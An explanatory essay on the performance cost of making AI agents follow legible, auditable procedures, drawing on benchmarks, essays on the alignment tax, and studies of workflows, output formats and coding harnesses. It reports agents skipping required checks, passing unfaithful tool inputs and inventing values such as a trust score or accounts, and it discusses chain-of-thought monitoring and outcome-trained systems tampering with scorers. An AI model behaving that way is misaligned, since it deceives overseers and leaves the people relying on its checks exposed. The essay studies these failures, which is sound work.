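# The performance cost of making AI agents follow legible, auditable procedures

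## What is being traded, and how the cost is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It picks an action, such as a database query, reads the result, and picks again until the task is finished. Organisations that use agents can let the model choose its own steps, or they can require steps that a person can read, check and reconstruct later. Under this requirement, the agent usually gets some answers wrong that an unconstrained agent would get right, uses more computation per task, or makes customers wait longer. In exchange, the organisation can find out what the agent did, which banks, hospitals and AI developers all have reasons to want.

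### One task, done two ways

A bank has to verify a company's identity before opening an account for it. Following a written procedure, a clerk might look the company up in the business register, find its owners, compare them with sanctions lists, score the risk, and then approve the application, refuse it or pass it to a senior colleague. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built from office procedures like this one. Its version of the business check has eight tools and 122 cases. The companies are fictitious and the tools return stored results.

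A free agent gets the whole procedure at once. The harness, the program around the model, puts the procedure's text and a list of tools into the prompt. The model requests one tool and gives the values to look up. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and makes its next request. The model usually writes out some reasoning along the way, called its chain of thought. Nothing forces the model to call the tools in order, or at all.

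In a fixed workflow, the bank's programmers decide the order of the steps in advance. Ordinary code queries the register, then the sanctions lists, and calls the model only for the parts that need reading, such as judging whether two spellings of a name refer to the same person. In *Building effective agents*, the software developer Simon Willison relays the same distinction from Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who define workflows as following predefined patterns and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) describes an intermediate design in which the model stays in its loop, but a server sends it the procedure one instruction at a time and waits for the model to report on each before sending the next.

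An agent can reach the right answer without doing the required checks. When Schabert and Peters gave four models the whole business-verification procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that had bypassed the prescribed tools. A bank that looked only at the answers would have counted these runs as successes. To catch them, it needs a monitor, which is a person or another model that reads the agent's actions or reasoning to look for error or misconduct.

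The bank, or the developer of its model, can impose legibility on the order of actions, the reasoning text or the training signal, and the performance loss occurs in a different place in each case.

The harness sets the order of actions. The model can no longer skip ahead or go back, and the additional exchanges take computation and time.

Requirements on an agent's reasoning text don't restrict its actions. The chain of thought must stay in language that a monitor can follow, which rules out private shorthand. It also rules out model designs that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers and write little of it down, and giving up those designs may reduce performance more.

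In training, a developer can reward each step (process supervision) or only the final result (outcome supervision). Rewarding steps costs money before anyone uses the model, because people or other models have to grade them. The model may also never learn a good method that no grader would approve.

An agent can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, a workflow may log eight tool calls in the correct order but still rely on a judgement that nobody can follow. An agent without a fixed workflow may skip the sanctions check and say so in its chain of thought.

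### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call this general kind of cost an *alignment tax*. The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry for the term comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is as competent as possible, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry attributes to him two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination among them, and the other is to reduce it by using methods that are easier to align.

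*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, divides the cost of aligning a model into three parts. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and human feedback that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before a product can ship. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. The training pipeline took about nine months the first time and would have taken about three once the data and code existed.

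How large a tax is acceptable depends on the competition. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. A tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no rival to undercut them. If such research would cost 1% of a new AI system's budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

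The tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment improves performance. The Alignment Forum's entry, *Alignment Tax*, treats zero as the best case, in which alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes that limit, and Leike had already given two examples of a negative tax. Fine-tuning for alignment sometimes raised benchmark scores, and human evaluators preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

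The legibility cost is narrower than the alignment tax. It is measured against the best unconstrained way of doing the same task, whereas the alignment tax is measured against an unaligned system. A legible agent can still pursue a bad aim, though people can see it doing so. A bank may also make its agents legible because a regulator requires it, without considering alignment.

### Reasons to expect a large cost, and a small one

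Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives the best-known reasons to expect that constraining agents will reduce their performance. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which computes the best route and displays it for a person to use or ignore. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would compute the best action and carry it out.

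Gwern's reply is partly economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system spends on each decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. As the software improves, the person also becomes a larger source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors as trivial as a misclick increasingly decided games.

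Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. Such a system can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games, but it surpassed human players only after playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, and it can do better where actions help. The same reasoning applies to workflows, because a free agent could always choose to follow the prescribed procedure. The best possible free agent can therefore never do worse than the workflow.

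The argument's weak point is the phrase "best possible". Gwern grants that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting. A real model with a long procedure in its prompt may lose its place, and the smallest model that Schabert and Peters tested gave more answers that were both correct and backed by the prescribed checks when it received one step at a time. Gwern was also writing about systems that can only advise, whereas an auditable agent still acts, which weakens much of the economic argument. One of Gwern's examples hints that competitive pressure might stop at auditable agents. By 2019, promises of human control in Pentagon papers had given way to autonomous weapons that people could audit afterwards.

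Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for checkable processes in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In their definition, a process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand, and its developers supervise the individual reasoning steps. Developers train an outcome-based system end to end and supervise only the final result.

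Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument about usefulness starts with tasks that give no timely result to train on, such as forecasts over decades or policy questions. People already trust some work of this kind because they understand how its parts fit together. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also give a smaller example, deciding whether to take iron supplements. The steps are to make the question precise, search for studies, discard those that are not randomised or have a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A reader can check each step without knowing whether the iron will help.

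Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that training on outcomes pushes a system towards whatever raises its score. Once the system is capable enough, that could include tampering with the sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the scoring. There is less room for this if people understand the role of each component and its builders have reasons to think it fills that role, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call "safety by construction". Labelling the components is not enough to achieve this. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but training tuned all its parts jointly for reward, so that component need not represent anything a person would recognise.

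Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that by any single metric, one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", and they note that structured systems lost out to it in computer vision and language processing. They hope that better process-based systems will reduce the pressure to switch, and that developers will already know how to build such systems if early outcome-based ones cause trouble.

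On this reading, the two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that training against a measurable target tends to beat hand-built structure on that target. They differ over how much valuable work has such a target, and over what happens as systems get better at meeting it. The bank's task is a difficult case for both sides because, while a benchmark has an answer key, a real bank may learn only years later, or never, that a company it approved was a front.

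### Measuring the difference

The legibility cost is the accuracy, money or time lost because an agent must work in a legible way, compared with the best unconstrained alternative. For accuracy, the cost is F(m, c, t) − L(m, c, t), where F is the share of tasks that a free agent gets right with model m, computation c and time t, and L is the share for the legible agent. Both agents must have the same model, computation and time. Invented figures for the bank, over 100 applications, show what happens when they do not.

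| Arrangement | Model | Correct | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free agent, one attempt | old | 78 | $0.02 | 30 s |
| Fixed workflow | new | 84 | $0.06 | 90 s |
| Free agent, one attempt | new | 87 | $0.02 | 30 s |
| Free agent, majority vote of three attempts | new | 90 | $0.06 | 90 s |

Suppose a bank replaces its old free agent with a workflow that runs on a newer model, and accuracy rises by six points. The gain comes from the new model, so it is not evidence that legibility improves accuracy. When both run on the same model, the workflow is three points less accurate than the free agent, and each application costs four cents more and takes a minute longer. If the free agent can use that extra money and time for two more attempts, the workflow is six points less accurate. The three-point loss with its added cost and time and the six-point loss at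 equal spending are two measures of the same gap, so they should not be added together. Schabert and Peters used the same model and the same wording of the procedure on both sides, and reported accuracy, cost and latency separately. They did not give the free agent the larger budget that the step-by-step version used, so their accuracy figures correspond to the three-point loss in this example.

Leike proposed a conversion in the other direction, which expresses lost accuracy as the extra computation the constrained system needs to catch up. If the system must always take the better of two attempts, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%, though the figure is 30% if the first attempt counts as one of the four. The conversion works only where repetition helps. A workflow that cannot look ahead may make the same mistake on every attempt,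 and then no amount of computation closes the gap.

Accuracy, money and delay are worth keeping separate partly because their relative weight depends on the user. If a wrong decision about an account costs the bank $50, three more errors per 100 applications cost $1.50 per application, and the four cents of extra computation hardly matter. In an office that sorts email, where an error costs five cents, the same increase in errors costs 0.15 cents per message, and computation is nearly all of the added cost. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* applies a similar separation to whole approaches to AI safety, and rates one of them as strong on performance, fairly strong on cost and weak on the date by which it would be ready. Delay can mean the seconds a customer waits or the months a team spends building the system, and the two are easily confused.

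The result also depends on what counts as correct. Suppose the free agent never ran the checks for 8 of its 87 correct answers. Its grounded accuracy, the share of tasks answered correctly by a run that also carried out the procedure, is then 79%. If the workflow ran the checks every time, its grounded accuracy is 84%, so it goes from three points behind the free agent to five points ahead. Grounded accuracy is the right measure if the law requires the checks, because skipping them is then a violation even when the answer is correct. Plain accuracy is enough if the bank only wants to know which companies are genuine.

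### Records that mislead

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether the agent followed the procedure. Schabert and Peters count a run as compliant if the model called at least half of the expected tools, or |C ∩ N| / |N| ≥ 0.5, where C is the set of tools it called and N is the set it should have called. They don't check the order of the calls, the values the model passed to the tools, or what it did with the results.

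In two reported cases, agents left a record that was not faithful, meaning that it did not reflect what actually produced the result. *MENTOR* (2026) describes runs on SOP-Bench's patient-registration procedure, which requires the agent to look up details such as insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. The agents often passed values that differed from what the lookups had returned. The simulated tool still produced the right output, and the benchmark's scorer, which does not check the inputs to tool calls, accepted the runs. Nandi and colleagues found a plainer case in a content-moderation procedure, where the agent made up a number between 0 and 100 when the tool for computing a user's trust score failed.

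The same problem is harder to solve for chains of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. They instead measure two properties that a monitor needs and a grader can see in the text. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. A second language model grades each from 0 to 4. A complete argument in a language the user cannot read would score high on coverage and low on legibility. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged above 95% of the maximum on both.

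Emmons and colleagues graded only hard problems that the models had solved, because they held that a hard problem forces a model to reason in its chain of thought. On an easy problem, the model may already have the answer and write the chain of thought to justify it. Much of the work of verifying a company is probably easy, such as looking up a name, comparing it with a list, or applying a threshold. For this work, a tidy chain of thought is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict, and the bank would do better to rely on the harness's log of which tools ran, with what inputs and results.

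## Business procedures released to the agent one step at a time

Schabert and Peters tested the bank's choice by giving four models the written procedures from SOP-Bench, either whole in the prompt or one step at a time from their server. In the step-by-step version, the model also filed a short structured report after each instruction.

The comparison covered 15,475 trials in 13 areas of office work, including classifying dangerous goods, registering patients, moderating content and handling customer complaints. All four models have open weights. Ministral 3 8B is small, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 are large, and Schabert and Peters classify Kimi K2.5 as a frontier model.

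Adherence is the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools. Among the runs that adhered to a given procedure, path consistency is the share that used the most common sequence of tool calls. Raw accuracy counts every correct answer, so it equals grounded accuracy plus the share of runs that got the right answer without following the procedure.

In the results below, the figure before each arrow is for putting the whole procedure in the prompt, and the figure after the arrow is for releasing it one step at a time. The results cover 12 of the 13 areas because the remaining one has too many branches for the adherence threshold to work.

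| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Grounded accuracy | Change in raw accuracy | Cost per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 → 95% | 53 → 58% | 61.0 → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 | 7 → 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 → 97% | 65 → 78% | 78.6 → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 | 33 → 94 |
| GLM 5 | 92 → 99% | 70 → 77% | 84.8 → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 | 32 → 75 |
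| Kimi K2.5 | 95 → 99% | 74 → 79% | 85.5 → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 | 37 → 81 |

Adherence rose significantly for every model. Path consistency rose clearly only for DeepSeek and GLM. Ministral followed the procedures much more often but took more distinct routes through them.

Releasing procedures one step at a time lowered the three stronger models' raw accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 points. Ministral's grounded accuracy rose by 6.5 points. The change in grounded accuracy equals the change in raw accuracy plus the fall in correct answers that skipped the procedure, which for Ministral is 2.3 + 4.2 = 6.5. About two-thirds of its gain came from answers that were already correct and now also follow the procedure, and the remaining 2.3 points are within the margin of error. Kimi's raw accuracy fell by 3.8 points and its correct answers that skipped the procedure fell by 2.1 points, so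 its grounded accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Releasing the procedure one step at a time doesn't seem to have improved the models' judgement. In runs where the models followed the procedure, Ministral's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.2%, and the other models' accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Schabert and Peters attribute the drop to hard cases that the models had previously abandoned or answered by a shortcut, but now worked through and often got wrong.

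Releasing the procedure one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. Much of the increase came from the harness, which resent the whole conversation to the model at every step without caching the text already processed. A better-engineered version would cost less. Even without caching, Ministral with steps cost less than half as much per run as Kimi without them. But Ministral made more errors, so whether it saves money overall depends on how much those errors cost.

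### Right answers without the checks

In the business-verification procedure, each model attempted 90 cases in each arrangement. A correct answer counts as unchecked if the model called fewer than half of the expected tools, and Schabert and Peters say the runs with unchecked answers used none of the verification tools.

| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, unchecked | Correct, by steps | Of these, unchecked |
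|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Releasing steps one at a time nearly eliminated unchecked correct answers, which had made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers, but it also reduced the total number of correct answers. Kimi's checked correct answers rose from 37 to 54, offsetting about half of the unchecked ones it lost. DeepSeek's fell from 37 to 35, and it also lost 36 unchecked correct answers, so its raw accuracy on this procedure fell by more than half.

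A model can get these cases right without looking anything up partly because the procedure is so explicit. Clearer rules make it easier to infer the likely verdict from the application form alone. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, Schabert and Peters compared SOP-Bench's original informal text with their own rewritten version, which spells out thresholds and exceptions. The share of correct answers that the model gave without checking rose from 0.3% with the original text to 5.1% with the rewritten version.

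A fault in the test could explain why a model was wrong more often when it ran the checks. Schabert and Peters found such a fault in a warehouse-inspection procedure, which they left out of the main results. The simulated barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that trusted the tool could score at most 58.7%. When DeepSeek received the procedure one step at a time, it used the tool and scored 45%. When it had the whole procedure in the prompt, it ignored the tool, read the barcode result from a column in the input data, and scored 57%. Schabert and Peters report no such defect in business verification, but DeepSeek's sharp drop in accuracy there would be easier to interpret if someone had checked the tools against the answer key.

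### Branching procedures

Releasing the procedure one step at a time helped most where the models had been ignoring it. On a procedure for detecting faked traffic, grounded accuracy rose by an average of 39.8 points across the four models, two of which had scored below 10% when given the whole text at once. The largest losses were in procedures that branch, where the next step depends on what the agent has just found. Accuracy fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 points on one of two procedures for detecting referral fraud.

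A model that has the whole procedure can read ahead and change course if a later rule fits the case better, but one that receives a single step at a time has to commit to a branch before reading what the other branches require. It also can't compensate for mistakes in the procedure. In the customer-service procedure, the test for whether a complaint needed escalation came before the test for whether it was already resolved. Models that received these steps in order matched the escalation rule before reaching the second test. In pilot runs, models scored 14 points lower when they received one step at a time than when the prompt contained the whole procedure.

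In this case, the records also showed at which steps runs went wrong, and a second AI agent used the records to put the tests in a better order in under a minute. The new order cut the gap to 4 points. With the whole procedure in the prompt, someone would have had to read through hundreds of conversations to find the same flaw. Schabert and Peters compare this with research on human workers, which found that strict checklists make people more consistent but less able to notice errors in the checklist.

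A natural remedy is to let the server choose the next step from the tool results, which Schabert and Peters leave to future work. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar design, in which ordinary code handles all loops, branches and stopping conditions, and calls the model only where a step needs judgement. The model may still decide which branch a case belongs to, but the program then takes that branch every time. They argue that a model's control decisions are samples from a probability distribution, so errors compound. If a model makes each decision correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets through fifty decisions without error in only about 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰).

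Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this overstates the problem. The empirical support is also thin. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, Qi and colleagues report a score of 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in at most 15 steps, against 72.1% in up to 100 steps for the same model on the public leaderboard. The two entries used different harnesses, and control flow was probably not the only difference. They also limit their claim to work with a known structure, and accept that open-ended research may go better when the model directs the work.

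### How much the steps themselves contributed

Step delivery, as Schabert and Peters implemented it, gives the agent shorter instructions, prevents it from seeing ahead, and adds some guidance to each step, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. They did not test these changes separately. Before the main runs, they also corrected several procedures using records that only step delivery produces, and they made these corrections on the same tasks they later scored. This probably favours step delivery somewhat. Because SOP-Bench's tools are simulated, the agents never had to handle a service that timed out or changed its interface.

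Step delivery guarantees part of the improvement in adherence, since the server holds back the next instruction until the model reports the current one done. The threshold of half the expected tools is also generous. If a run must call every expected tool to count as adherent, adherence falls under step delivery for the two strongest models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Schabert and Peters don't consider this strict version reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each case needs and the result changes with the method of reconstructing the list. Unchecked answers fall for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the stronger models the result depends on the definition.

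One robustness check excludes two branching procedures whose expected tools had to be estimated from the models' own successful runs. Without them, the gains in grounded accuracy grow to 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek, and GLM and Kimi no longer lose anything. This is less reassuring than it looks, because one of the excluded procedures is video classification, where step delivery did the most damage.

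Rewriting the procedures had a larger effect than delivering them one step at a time. In the preliminary study, DeepSeek's raw accuracy was 60.8% with SOP-Bench's informal text and 82.6% with a rewritten version that named the exact tool for each step and marked requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD. Delivering the rewritten text one step at a time lowered accuracy to 78.0%. An organisation that adopted the rewritten text and step delivery together would see a gain of 17 points and might credit step delivery, even though accuracy was higher with the rewritten text alone.

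A smaller test of office work in finance had a similar result. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, tested 12 tasks, each written in two versions. The high-autonomy brief for one task asked the agent to find discrepancies in the beneficiaries of a trust and produce a spreadsheet. The low-autonomy brief listed five steps, specified the columns, told the agent where to find local copies of the files, and required it to upload the result. An agent running on GPT-4o passed 34 of 49 checkpoints and completed four tasks with the low-autonomy briefs, compared with 24 checkpoints and two tasks with the high-autonomy briefs. It took slightly more steps with the low-autonomy briefs, but the average cost fell from $0.137 to $0.124 because it wasted less effort on failed attempts.

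Milsom presents this as an effect of autonomy, but the detailed briefs also contained information that the short ones lacked. Much of the gain came from the agent being able to find its files. When it couldn't reach them, it sometimes invented a set of accounts and carried on. The share of checkpoints passed rose from about 57% to 82% on analytical tasks. It stayed at about 35% on tasks that required sending messages or arranging meetings, because the agent struggled to operate the chat and calendar software. Twelve pairs of tasks with one older model are limited evidence, but they show that a more prescriptive brief need not cost more.

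### Whether filling in a form hurts

Legible workflows usually require the model to write in a fixed format. In Schabert and Peters' design, the agent files a structured report after each step, and tool calls have a fixed format in any harness. If these formats made models reason worse, almost every auditable agent would be affected.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, which puts each piece of data in a named field. The effect depended on the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a medical-diagnosis dataset, perhaps because the format narrowed its choice of answers. When models answered in prose and converted the answer afterwards, they performed almost as well as they did with no required format.

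In November 2024, the software company .txt, which makes the format-enforcement library Outlines, published a rebuttal by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the prose and JSON conditions had used different prompts, and that one of the JSON prompts told the model it "must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt reran three tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, enforcing the format now slightly improved accuracy, from 77% to 78% on school mathematics, from 73% to 77% on joining the last letters of four names, and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects.

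The criticism of the prompts is sound. The reruns are weaker evidence, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point difference is six answers. Both conditions in that test also asked for JSON and differed only in whether software enforced it, so the test doesn't show whether asking for JSON itself does harm.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and chooses it from a probability distribution. Enforcement removes every token that would break the format and rescales the rest:

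p′(xₜ | x₍<t₎) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · 1[xₜ is valid]

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<t₎ is the text so far, and the last term is 1 for a valid token and 0 otherwise. Across six open-weight models, four formats and three reasoning benchmarks, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Asking for the format did not lower scores on average for three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when software enforced XML, a tagged format, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

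*Inference for Reasoning Models* reached the opposite conclusion about the cause in November 2026. Across the three models it covers, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The effects vary so much between models that an average over a few of them is a poor guide to the effect on another.

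*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that JSON cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 88.7% to 52.5%, although Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. Lee and colleagues asked for a reasoning field and an answer, whereas Fan's 1,774-character instructions required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step. Haiku lost accuracy largely because it reached its output limit before finishing. When asked for the same content in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains eight points of the loss, and the rest came from having to put the work into JSON.

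Fan attributes the pattern to spare capacity, meaning that a model can manage the form as well as the task unless the task is already near the limit of its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing on the same problems, while GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the output allowance. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points (seven of 133 answers) on harder competition problems. But spare capacity doesn't easily explain why Haiku lost accuracy when Sonnet didn't, since the two were almost equally accurate without the form, at 88.7% and 89.3%. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

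Fan's most relevant result for agents is that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when the harness forced it to submit its answer through a tool. The model filled in the tool's fields without any visible working first. Tam and colleagues' results had suggested a remedy in 2024, which is to let the model reason in prose and then fill in the form. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss this way, but this required a second call to the model and about twice as many tokens.

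Schabert and Peters' agents filed each report after completing the step, and reporting in that order is harmless. Filling in the forms therefore probably explains little of the accuracy their stronger models lost, and the missing shortcuts and the branching procedures probably explain more. Schabert and Peters did not test this explanation.

### A committee against a single agent

Evidence from portfolio management suggests that a prescribed process can itself cause failures. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) had the same models manage share portfolios in two ways. In the structured version, six agents with separate roles, such as analyst, portfolio manager and risk officer, worked in a fixed order, each with only the tools for its job. In the autonomous version, one agent had all 19 tools and an investment mandate, and chose its own steps and their order. The harness kept the same tamper-evident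 log of both, so the comparison separates the effect of the prescribed process from that of record-keeping.

Five models first traded on historical data for the year to June 2026, but one never finished a structured run. The other four scored higher as committees on Qu and Chen's composite of five measures. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, scored 72.9 as a committee and 35.1 without one. But two of the five measures aren't comparable between the arrangements, partly because the committee's rules affect them. On the other three, only DeepSeek did better as a committee. All four models had higher returns relative to volatility as committees, but the test covered a single rising market.

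The second trial used live prices and simulated money over 18 trading days in June and July 2026, with six newer models. All six scored higher as single agents than as committees, including on the comparable measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led, scoring 83.6 alone and 52.7 as a committee. These results fit Schabert and Peters' finding that weaker models gain more from external structure, and coding agents show a similar dependence on model strength. However, the trial doesn't test that idea cleanly, because the models, trial length and trading frequency all changed together.

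Several models failed at following the process rather than at investing. In seven attempts as a committee, Qwen3-235B never completed more than 10 of 26 rounds, though it finished all five of its autonomous runs. As a committee, it kept calling the same analysis tools until its context was full, then produced no output. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also run as a committee, produced output that the harness couldn't parse in about 10 of 26 rounds, but its investment returns looked healthy because the harness retried. DeepSeek V3.1 was far less reliable when run autonomously than as a committee.

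In the live trial, two single agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, made no trades on 9 and 8 of 18 days respectively. The log showed that Gemini had used up its allowed tool calls before submitting a portfolio, and that MiniMax had submitted one in an invalid format. The harness treated both failures as decisions to hold. Qu and Chen then changed the harness to repair small format errors and to retry failed decisions with an explanation of the error. Both models traded on all six remaining days. There was no control group, but the result suggests that checking an agent's output can remove some failures without prescribing its steps.

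Qu and Chen also used the logs to compare what the agents wrote with what they bought. A separate model graded how well each portfolio followed from the agent's stated analysis, and the average score in the historical trial was 2.1 out of 5. Some agents praised particular shares and then bought equal amounts of everything. Claude Haiku 4.5, run as a committee, had the best return relative to its volatility of any reliable configuration, but the lowest score for coherence between its analysis and its trades. Part of the mismatch came from the harness, which ran the agents' choices through an optimiser and a set of position limits before placing orders.

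## Hand-built pipelines against free coding agents

Researchers have compared fixed workflows with free agents for longer in software repair than in office work. SWE-bench, the usual test, gives a system a bug report and the code from an open-source Python project. The bug counts as fixed if the project's tests pass after the system changes the code. Most systems that attempted SWE-bench in early 2024 were agents that chose which files to open and which commands to run. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that followed a fixed workflow instead.

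Agentless always follows the same three stages, so the model never decides what to do next. First, the model locates the bug by picking suspicious files from a list of the project's contents, then the relevant classes and functions in those files, then the lines to edit. Second, it writes several candidate patches. Third, ordinary code runs the project's existing tests and some new ones that the model has written to reproduce the bug, discards the patches that fail, and takes a majority vote among the rest. Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, at least as many as any open-source agent had. The average cost was $0.70 per bug.

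In 2024, a legible, fixed workflow outperformed free agents on this benchmark. Xia and colleagues argued that the models of the time often misused their tools and rarely recovered from an early wrong decision, so a design that left them few decisions did better. Wang and Huang (2026) still cite Agentless in *Mingbird* as evidence that a deliberately narrow harness can beat an agent.

Models have since learned to do much of what Agentless did for them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself. According to the survey, SWE-agent, an early free agent, showed that better commands for viewing and editing files could substantially raise SWE-bench scores with the same model. Newer harness improvements seem to matter less. *How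 Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) cites a study by Sghaier and colleagues of 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses, which found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same. These findings suggest that Agentless has lost its advantage, but neither comes from rerunning it with a current model, so they don't measure any lead that free agents now have.

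### From a chat to a free session

Software repair lacks a controlled comparison, but Brilliantov and colleagues ran one in machine-learning engineering. Their main test, MLE-bench, consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the data and submits predictions, and the test ranks them against the human entries. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. They used 30 of the 75 competitions and gave every arrangement the same graphics processor and memory. Within each comparison, they also kept the model and time limit the same. Most runs used GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model.

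Brilliantov and colleagues started with a chat arrangement, in which the model receives the task and a summary of the data and replies with a complete program. The harness runs the program and returns any error message for the model to correct. In the next arrangement, a coding session, the model can open the data files, run commands and debug its own program, but it may carry out only one full training run and must write up its design. With six hours for either arrangement, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did far better in the coding session than in the chat, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, also benefited. Moving from the chat to the coding session had the largest effect they measured.

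Faulty tasks may account for some of the difference. In three of the 29 competitions behind this comparison, the test data folder still contained the answers or data that revealed them, and a model that can browse the folder is more likely to find them. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired these tasks before comparing their agent with other people's harnesses.

A 24-hour limit leaves time for several coding sessions, so the harness needs a rule for which earlier solution the next session should build on. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four rules. The harness could start afresh every time and keep the best result, continue from the latest solution, continue from the best one so far, or use a formula called UCB1, which picks the solution n with the highest value of

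R(n) = r(n) / (N − 1) + 0.75 · √( ln(N + 1) / (k(n) + 1) )

Here N is the number of solutions so far, k(n) is the number built directly on n, and r(n) is the rank of the best score that n or anything built on it has reached, with the worst ranked zero. The first term favours solutions that have led to good scores, and the second favours those that the harness has rarely built on. No rule was significantly better than any other.

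Brilliantov and colleagues then dropped the rules and gave the agent a single 24-hour session, a setup they call Malena. The agent decides when to refine a solution, when to start again and what to submit. If it stops early, the harness sends a message giving the time left and prompting it to continue. Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs on the 29 competitions (95% interval 54.8% to 63.9%).

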